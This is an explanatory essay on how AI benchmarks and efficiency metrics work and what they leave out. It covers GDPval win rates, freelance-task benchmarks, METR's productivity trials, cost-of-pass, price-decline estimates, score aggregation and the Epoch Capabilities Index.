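Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in GDPval's 2025 results. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons and preferred the human's work in the other 52.4%. Because ties count as successes, parity is above 50%. For example, if a fifth of the comparisons between two equally good professionals were ties, each would win 40% and score 60%. The 47.6% was therefore further from parity than it looks. Epoch AI republishes GDPval results and shows wins alone by default, with wins plus ties as an option.

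By April 2026, this choice mattered much less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if a third of GPT-5.5's comparisons had been ties, it would have won just over half outright.

It is less clear who did the grading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* attributed that model's 70.9% to "expert human judges", but the company didn't identify the graders when it announced GPT-5.5's 84.9%.

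A more recent ranking uses no human graders. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the 220 public tasks itself. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top three means little. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of three AI models, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, judges each pair, and a tie counts as half a win. The judges compare models only with other models, and the scale is anchored to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. An employer therefore can't tell from a rating of 1866 whether a model's work is better than a professional's.

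Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, while an experimental AI grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Both figures count a tie set against a win or a loss as half an agreement. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, two graders tossing coins would score about 50%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, so for the strongest it was presumably below 71%. The AI grader also agreed less with experts when judging capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers.

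OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model. Averaging them reduces random disagreement but doesn't settle what good work is. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Different occupations use different formats, so appearance may not explain the whole gap. Still, a client who will paste the figures into their own template has reason to rank the two models differently from one who needs finished slides.

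A win rate also counts every loss equally. The researchers showed a group of GPT-5's losses to new experts, who rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. About 3% were catastrophic, which includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. In 23% of cases, the new experts thought the model's work was better than the human's, and most of the other losses were acceptable but weaker. The paper puts GPT-5's win rate at 39%. If the same proportions hold for all its losses, and work not rated bad or catastrophic counts as usable, then about 82% of all its work was usable and a little under 2% was catastrophic. The usable share would matter most to an office that wants rough drafts, but a clinic would care most about the catastrophic failures.

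### From win rates to time saved

OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described models as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, with a warning that this leaves out human oversight. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens when an expert checks the work. An expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task (*H*) and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt (*R*). If the model takes *M* minutes and has a win rate of *w*, and the expert redoes every task on which the model loses, the expected time is

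M + R + (1 − w)H

On its own, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert. When the expert reviewed one GPT-5 attempt and redid the work if necessary, the expert finished only 1.12 times faster than without the model. If the expert kept asking for new attempts until one was good enough, the speedup rose to 1.39 times. The formula gives a saving only when the model's win rate, *w*, is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, about 28%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the expert down.

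The result depends heavily on when the expert chooses to redo the model's work. The calculation assumes that the expert redoes anything a human would have done better. If the expert instead accepted anything usable, and 82% of GPT-5's work was usable, one attempt would make the expert about 2.2 times as fast. The model would be no better, but the expert would be accepting some weaker work. The researchers also note that they left out the time people spend reviewing one another's work and the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

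### Paying by the job

GDPval estimates prices from wages, while two other benchmarks use prices from the freelance market. *SWE-Lancer* (2025), by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, consists of 1,488 software tasks from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. On a coding task, a model earns the full price if its code passes a set of tests and nothing otherwise. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about $400,000.

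More than half of the benchmark's million dollars is for choosing between proposals rather than writing code. In 724 management tasks, together worth about $585,000, the model has to pick the proposal that the original managers picked. Each choice is worth about $810 on average, compared with about $540 for each of the 764 coding tasks. In the public part of the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 45% of the management tasks right but only 26% of the coding tasks. A year later, in February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 81.4% of the same public coding tasks.

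The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a wider range of freelance work, including game development, architecture and video animation. Its 240 projects took freelancers about 29 hours and cost about $630 on average. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were cheaper than average, so it earned under 1.4% of the available money (less than $2,000 of $144,000).

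GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of these projects, about a month after it had a win rate of 39% on GDPval. Both results can be right, because the freelance projects were longer and involved more design, sound and animation, while GDPval's tasks came mostly from offices. But someone who took the GDPval figure as the share of valuable work that AI could do would get an estimate more than 20 times higher than someone who used the freelance figure. Both results describe models from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

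### Measuring people instead of products

METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools help software developers get more done. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

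The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This is a good reason to distrust productivity figures based on workers' own reports. The developers may still have been right to like the tools, and most of them kept using Cursor after the trial. People may reasonably prefer work that takes longer but is less tiring, though a metric based on hours counts the extra time as a loss.

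METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design. Developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

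The first trial is therefore sound evidence about experienced developers using early 2025 tools, but poor evidence about anyone using AI now. The second suggests a speed-up but can't establish its size.

### Is market value the right yardstick?

People were arguing about what GDP leaves out long before anyone used it to choose AI tasks. In *If Women Counted* (1988), Marilyn Waring, a former member of New Zealand's parliament, attacked the international accounting rules under which cooking, cleaning and raising children at home don't count as production. Accountants are inconsistent in using the lack of a price to justify excluding this unpaid work, because they estimate the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants in their own houses and add it to GDP. They make no such estimate for the care that people give one another at home. The estimated rent is part of real estate, one of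 GDPval's nine sectors.

In 2009, a commission set up by the French president Nicolas Sarkozy and led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended paying more attention to household income and its distribution, unpaid work, health and the environment. The commission wanted to keep GDP as a measure of market production but objected to its misuse as a measure of well-being. Similarly, GDPval is a reasonable test of paid work that ends in a digital file, but its name makes it easy to mistake for a test of how much good a model could do.

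A strong argument for using market prices is that anyone can check them. GDPval takes its sector shares and wages from published US statistics. If OpenAI had instead asked a panel to rate how much each occupation matters, the ratings would have depended on whom OpenAI chose for the panel. A wage at least shows that someone was willing to pay for the work. Critics can also use the public figures to redo the ranking by headcount, or price unpaid care at a professional carer's wage, and see what changes.

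This defence works well for predicting where AI will affect payrolls, but less well for deciding which work most needs help, because what people will pay depends on what they have. A wealthy client can pay more for tax planning than a poor family can pay for legal help, even if the tax planning is no more important. Market prices also don't determine the 60% cut-off or the choice of 30 tasks for every occupation.

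The economist Erik Brynjolfsson raises a different problem, which better prices wouldn't fix. *The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that measuring machines by how well they imitate people encourages developers to build substitutes for workers. As machines replace workers, they lose bargaining power and income shifts to the machines' owners. AI that lets people do new things keeps their labour valuable and can also create more wealth. Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine that someone had automated all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most later progress came from doing things nobody had done before.

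GDPval's standard is a document that a professional has already produced, so it has no task for a tool that helps a nurse notice something no nurse could have noticed before. OpenAI says, in effect, that AI can take over routine tasks and leave people more time for the parts of their jobs that need judgment. That is possible, since an employer can use the same model to support an accountant or to replace one, whatever its benchmark score. But a benchmark can influence what developers build. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, it had already trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could raise the score, and the score rose.

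## What does an efficiency metric count as a cost?

An employer who knows what a piece of work is worth, whether from wages or from freelance prices, still needs to know what it costs to get that work from an AI system. Efficiency metrics bring in the cost through a ratio:

efficiency = useful output / counted input

An efficiency metric compares an output with an input, and people choose what to count as each. The output may be correct answers, finished reports or completed levels of a game. The input may be money, tokens, computing operations, energy, time or the number of actions a system takes. Evaluators usually leave out the time people spend checking results, the work of labelling training data, the harm that errors cause, and a data centre's effects on local air and water. They often do so for practical reasons, since harm is harder to measure than tokens, but leaving something out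 affects the score in the same way as giving it a weight of zero.

A cost that evaluators do count can also mislead. If a developer cuts its annotators' pay and passes the saving on to customers, a metric based on price will show a gain in efficiency, even though the annotators did the same work.

### When the cheaper system costs more

Suppose a shipping firm can choose between two AI systems that fill in customs forms. System P costs $2 per try and succeeds 80% of the time. System Q costs $1 per try and succeeds 60% of the time. If the firm keeps trying until a form is right, and the tries are independent, the average cost per success is the price of a try divided by the success rate, which is $2.50 for P and $1.67 for Q.

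Researchers call this ratio "cost-of-pass". *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that it fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, two mathematics benchmarks.

Now suppose that every failure costs the firm *L*, perhaps because a parcel sits at the border. The average cost of a success becomes

(c + (1 − p)L) / p

If *L* is $5, P costs $3.75 per success and Q costs $5.00, so P is now cheaper. The two cost the same when *L* is $2. As with the housing office's missed emergencies, the exact figure matters much less than whether the firm counts the loss at all. If the customer bears the cost of the late parcel, the firm's accounts will still show $1.67 for Q.

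Checking has a similar effect. If someone must inspect every form, at $2 each, both systems cost $5.00 per success. At a wage of $40 an hour, $2 pays for three minutes, so P is the better choice if each check takes longer.

The calculation also assumes that trying again helps. METR's data suggest that an AI system often fails repeatedly at the same task. If Q fails on the same 40% of forms every time, the firm will have to give those to a clerk. Suppose each system gets one try per form and the clerk charges *H* dollars for each form it fails. P then costs 2 + 0.2*H* dollars per form and Q costs 1 + 0.4*H*, so P is cheaper when the clerk charges more than $5 per form.

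### Operations, parameters and seconds

AI researchers debated which inputs to count before they had many commercial prices to compare. *Green AI* (2019) objected to "Red AI", research whose computing costs and carbon emissions were rising rapidly, and proposed that researchers report efficiency alongside accuracy. It recommended counting floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The proposal was openly based on values, since it aimed to help the environment and make research more inclusive.

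The number of operations a model performs turned out to be an unreliable guide to its other costs. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared language models by operations, speed and number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in layer after layer, so it looks efficient by parameter count but not by operation count. The reverse is true of the Switch Transformer, which has a huge number of parameters but uses only some of them for each input.

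Fewer operations do not guarantee a faster model. Dehghani and colleagues note that some designs cut operations by several orders of magnitude without a comparable gain in speed, partly because chips spend so much time fetching data from memory. Speed can also mean either how many requests a system handles per second or how long each person waits. A system that processes 100 requests together in one second handles 100 requests per second, but each person waits one second for an answer.

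Many of these choices have little to do with morality. A phone maker with limited memory should care about the number of parameters, and a company that constantly retrains a recommendation system should care about the cost of training. Once someone has said what the model is for, the facts largely determine which input to count. But a researcher may report only the measure on which a new model does well, and Dehghani and colleagues say researchers can do this unknowingly.

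Different measures still give different results for current hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

### Counting moves instead of money

None of these measures includes the number of moves a player makes, which is what ARC-AGI-3 counts. If a system takes at least as many moves as the human baseline, its score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the baseline and *a* is the system's number of moves. A system that takes 100 moves when the baseline is 10 therefore scores 1%.

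*ARC-AGI-3* counts only moves that affect the game, not a system's reasoning, tool use or retries inside the model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a study of AI systems playing the games, describes these as "zero-cost internal computation". A system that reasoned for an hour before each of ten moves would score 100% on that level, while one that made 20 moves in a few seconds would score 25%.

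The designers give good reasons for counting moves. It penalizes blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison between people and machines. Fewer moves also mean less exposure to danger, so the metric suits a robot in a chemistry laboratory, where a wrong action could start a fire and an extra minute of thought does little harm. It is a poor guide for a company that pays for every token of reasoning. However, ARC Prize does plot the cost of each run alongside the score on its leaderboard, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports token use as well as the official score.

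Money also affects the official test indirectly. Because a full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars, ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times the human baseline on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing at that point would earn only 4% for the level. But if the cut-off also ends the game, a system that reaches the limit on an early level can't attempt the later ones, which carry more weight.

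In November 2026, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. As with GPT-6 Astra, the lower score shows how well the model plays with minimal support, and the higher one is closer to what a customer would want to know. Neither score accounts for how much computing the model used between moves.

### What fell thirteenfold?

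The best-known recent claim about AI efficiency uses price as the input. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes a longer report from Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The researchers fixed a score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found the cheapest way to reach it at different dates.

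In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

Prices fell very fast whichever benchmark was used, but the rate varied, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The rate depends more on how long ago a model first reached a given score. The price of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on which level of performance it held fixed.

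A low price for one score is also weak evidence about the price of a higher one. Dehghani and colleagues similarly point out that, in training, the method that reaches a target first may take longer to reach a slightly higher one, or never reach it. Someone who needs 90% on GPQA Diamond can't infer the price of that score from Luna's price for 75%.

Other ways of holding quality constant give much smaller price declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices and estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores. Zhu then calculated how the price per token changed between January 2025 and July 2026, both for a constant level of capability across all models on sale and for each model individually.

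| What stays the same | Change in price per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score, reached in the cheapest way | Falls 13-fold, or about 92% | Roodman and Bye |
| Capability, across all models on sale | Falls about 40% | Zhu |
| The model | Falls about 7% | Zhu |
| Nothing (average list price of the models on sale) | Rises about 7% | Zhu |

These figures are compatible. The first applies to someone who is content with an old level of performance and switches to whichever model provides it most cheaply. The third applies to a company that built its software around one model and stayed with it. The figures also cover different periods, and Roodman and Bye measured the cost of answering a question, while Zhu measured the price of a token.

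Still, these differences may not explain the whole gap. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Zhu's 40% estimate has a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. In Zhu's central estimate, all of that decline came in 2025, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

A lower token price doesn't always make a task cheaper. If the price of a token halves but a new model writes three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. Zhu tried to estimate the price of a completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen, and withdrew a result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. Zhu's data included only 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest way to reach some level of performance in Epoch's study, so the data can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

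Roodman and Bye's figure also leaves out retries and human approval. A reader commented under their article that finished work requires both, and that its cost probably falls more slowly. In the customs forms example, if a try with system Q costs $1 and a check costs $2, a success costs $5.00. Cutting the price of a try 13-fold, to about 8 cents, reduces the cost of a success only to $3.46, or by 31%. Further cuts would barely lower that cost unless checking also became cheaper.

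### Lower prices, larger bills

The 13-fold estimate doesn't measure total spending, which also depends on how much people use AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising sharply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

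Falling prices can lead people to buy more. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile for more purposes. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks the more someone spends on running them. AI customers therefore have a further reason to spend when prices fall, since they can use the savings to get better answers.

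The estimate also does not measure energy use, because a price includes the seller's profit or loss as well as the cost of electricity and chips. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. When that premium disappears, the price falls but the model uses as much electricity as before. Another reader of their article asked how far investors' money was subsidizing prices. Even if each task does need less energy, total energy use can rise if the number of tasks grows faster than the energy per task falls.

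An evaluator who measures energy directly has to decide which energy to count. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, discuss this choice in medical imaging. Researchers can adapt a large general model to read scans, which takes relatively little training, or train a small specialized model, which uses less energy each time it runs. Suppose adapting the large model takes 10 kilowatt-hours plus 0.02 per scan, while the small one takes 100 to train plus 0.005 per scan. After 6,000 scans, both have used 130 kilowatt-hours. The large model therefore uses less energy in a clinic that will read fewer scans than that, and the small one uses less in a hospital that will read more.

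The comparison is simple arithmetic with these invented figures, but it is harder to decide whether the clinic should also count a share of the energy the developer used to create the large model, and how to divide that energy among the model's users. Adding up kilowatt-hours also treats electricity from a coal plant beside a town the same as electricity from a distant dam. Adding up litres of water has a similar problem, because a litre matters more in a drought.

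### Who gains when AI gets cheaper?

Some critics argue that efficiency is a political value even when everyone agrees on the measurements. In the doctoral thesis *Automating Ambiguity*, which draws on joint research, Birhane (2021) lists efficiency as the fourth most common value in influential machine learning papers. Birhane describes such values as "seemingly neutral", arguing that pursuing efficiency favours some users and uses over others.

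People can use the same saving in different ways. A laboratory that halves the cost of training a model could make it affordable to groups with half the laboratory's budget, or could spend the same amount as before on a model twice as large. Both are gains in efficiency, but only a laboratory that already has a large budget benefits from the second.

Another reason is that the people who save money may not be the ones harmed by the errors. Birhane writes that people at the margins of society are harmed most when these systems fail, while the large technology companies and elite universities that create them benefit most. If the housing office's system A, which labelled more repair requests correctly overall than system B, also cost half as much, it would produce more than twice as many correct labels per dollar. Yet A got most of the letters in languages other than English wrong, while B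 got nearly all of them right. Choosing A would save the office money, but much of the harm from its errors would fall on the tenants who wrote those letters.

Defenders of efficiency reply that lower costs give more people access to AI. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the most advanced models. Baxter and Germani add that research that isn't easy in rich countries may be impossible in poorer ones, so reusable models can help scientists there choose and pursue their own questions. They also warn that those scientists could come to depend on whichever country hosts the models.

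The reply is strong on access. A clinic that couldn't afford a given level of performance in January 2025 may well be able to afford it now, which would be a benefit whatever the developer's motives. But cheaper access doesn't fix the housing office's errors, and it could spread them if more offices buy system A. It also gives the clinic little influence over what developers build next. While the price of last year's performance has been falling, the cost of competing to build the most advanced models has risen sharply. Anthropic's annual rate of spending on computing and infrastructure is now about 90 times what it was in 2023.

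## How does combining scores decide which model is better and how fast AI improves?

Most buyers want a model that does more than one thing well, so someone has to combine its scores on different tests. Suppose two models, A and B, get these percentages of answers right.

| | Coding | Maths | Writing | Average with equal weights | Average with half the weight on coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
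| Model A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 63.75 |

Model B is ahead if coding, maths and writing count equally, but model A is ahead if coding counts for half. If maths and writing share the remaining weight equally, A takes the lead once coding counts for more than about 38%, so a small disagreement about the importance of coding can change which model ranks first.

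Weighting tests equally is still a choice, because it gives each subject a weight that depends on how many tests someone wrote for it. Suppose the designer splits the coding test into one for Python and one for Java, and each model scores the same on both as it did on the original. The plain average of the four tests is now 67.5 for A and 63.75 for B, the same as if the original coding test had half the total weight.

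*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) says that benchmarks which rank systems by their average score follow "unspoken utilitarian principles". Utilitarians add up welfare regardless of who gets it. An average likewise adds up points regardless of which task they come from, so A's strength in coding can make up for its weakness in writing. An office that needs one model for everything might prefer to rank models by their worst score, which would put B first because its worst score is 60 and A's is 50.

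Weights don't always matter. If B scored higher than A on all three tests, it would win whatever positive weights anyone chose.

### Tests as voters

Combining scores is similar to combining votes in an election, a problem economists have studied. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark's tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Some benchmarks average the models' scores. Others use only each model's rank on each task, which avoids assuming that a point in coding is worth the same as a point in writing.

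Using only the order of the models on each task creates a different problem. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt's version, which applies to at least three models and three tasks, has four conditions. The rule must work for every possible pattern of rankings, and no single task may determine the result by itself. If one model ranks above another on every task, it must also rank above it in the benchmark. The order of two models must depend only on how those two rank against each other on each task, not on which other models are included.

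Popular benchmarks of this kind break the last condition. They rank models by how many head-to-head comparisons each wins across all tasks. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models, best first | Order after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each before model 4 is added. Model 2 beats model 4 on all nine tasks, but model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 takes the lead by 19 wins to 16. The relative order of models 1 and 2 on each task has not changed.

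Zhang and Hardt tested eleven benchmarks that combine rankings and seven that average scores to see how serious such problems are in practice. They gave each benchmark a diversity score, which is 0 if the models rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings look random. They then searched for the changes that would most disturb the overall ranking without changing the order of the models on any task.

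For the benchmarks that combine rankings, researchers started with the top fifth of the models and added others from the rest. In more than half of these benchmarks, the additions could move at least one model half the length of the table or further.

In benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores on that task closer together but, on average, doesn't change their order. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst such change reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks are more similar, had a diversity of 0.13, and only 12% of pairs could be reversed. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96, although the plot also includes artificial benchmarks at both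 extremes.

Adding random answers to a task has the same effect on an average as giving the task less weight. So for averaged benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt measured how much the ranking depends on the weights, though they call these changes irrelevant. Their main test let one task count for about 100 times as much as another, which few people would defend. In a milder version, no task could count for more than twice as much as another. They could still reverse the order of 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one of its 100 models about 45 places. These are worst cases that they searched for, but two reasonable people could easily differ by a factor of two about how much mathematics matters.

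Arrow's theorem assumes that any pattern of rankings can occur, so its conclusion may not apply to real tasks, which may not produce every pattern. In the example with nine tasks, the majorities form a circle: model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five. Such circles are unlikely if the tasks largely measure one shared ability, but tasks that agree closely also add little information to one another. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines when several criteria can give a consistent ranking.

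### The same results on three scales

A ranking can't show how much better one model is than another or how fast models are improving. It is an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. Measuring gaps and rates of improvement requires a scale such as an interval scale, where equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius.

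Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each takes the same test.

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model | Progress appears to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of a right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | stay steady |
| Success rate | 50% | 73% | 88% | slow down |
| Odds of a right answer | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | speed up |

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. All three rows describe the same test results and put the models in the same order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, uses the same percentages as chances of beating someone on a maths test and argues that going from 50% to 73% to 88% doesn't amount to gaining two equal units of mathematical ability.

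The scale used to average several tests can also change which model ranks higher. With equal weights, model B had an average success rate of 65%, compared with 63.3% for model A. Averaging the odds (right answers per wrong answer) instead puts A ahead by about 2.2 to 1.9, because its 80% in coding becomes odds of 4.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare models over long periods. This is hard because the best models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common.

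Their method resembles item response theory, which education researchers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%. The index therefore treats the log-odds row of the table as the steady one.

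The formula can put models that never took the same test on the same scale. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a middle model scores 88% on it. On a harder benchmark, the middle model scores 27% and a new model scores 73%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, each model is two units above the one before it, so the new model is four units above the old one.

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They included only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Standard item response theory uses the answers to individual questions, but these often aren't public, so they used each benchmark's overall score. They acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would therefore roughly double its weight, as it did for the coding test.

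The scores don't determine the units of capability and difficulty. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The choice of units is therefore harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues set the units by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI rescales its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

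The choice of benchmarks matters more. By mid-2026 Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks, and it looks for ones that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". They cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic work, in which a model acts over many steps. Ho and colleagues say their selection was probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. They also found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern, so adding more image tests would probably raise Gemini relative to Claude.

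Small changes of this kind could easily reorder the best models. In Epoch AI's scores up to August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, each with a 90% interval of about ±3 points. In November 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez published a new version of the method that gives better-justified intervals and allows direct comparisons between models, but better statistics can't determine how much image tests should count.

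General trends are less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated the growth rate 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The median was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the trend, but it can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

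A different index can also lead to the same conclusion. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, relies on gaps between models' ECI scores. When it used Artificial Analysis's index instead, which was possible for 55% of the papers, its first two results kept the same direction.

Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, which it also uses in its safety policy. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months on this version, while outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch's index. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agentic tasks. But a reader pointed out that the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's figures. Both results therefore come from the same data, and the difference between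 them isn't evidence about the mix of benchmarks.

### Did progress nearly double in speed?

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues had found a similar change, a 1.95-fold increase, just short of their twofold threshold for an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend combining it with other evidence.

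Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for that evidence in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of trend to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well each trend predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

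Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described it best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI more recently estimated that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them for. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss an acceleration.

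### Points without natural units

The claim that progress nearly doubled in speed assumes that an ECI point always represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Critics object that benchmark scores, unlike metres or hours, have no natural units that could make this true.

The ECI's equal steps come from its formula. Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which a benchmark's score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well. In that version, going from 50% to 73% to 88% is a slowdown rather than two equal steps. A critic could also count each point above 128, roughly the best score in April 2024, as half a point. The models' ranking would stay the same, but the later growth would fall from 15 points a year to 7.5, and the acceleration would disappear.

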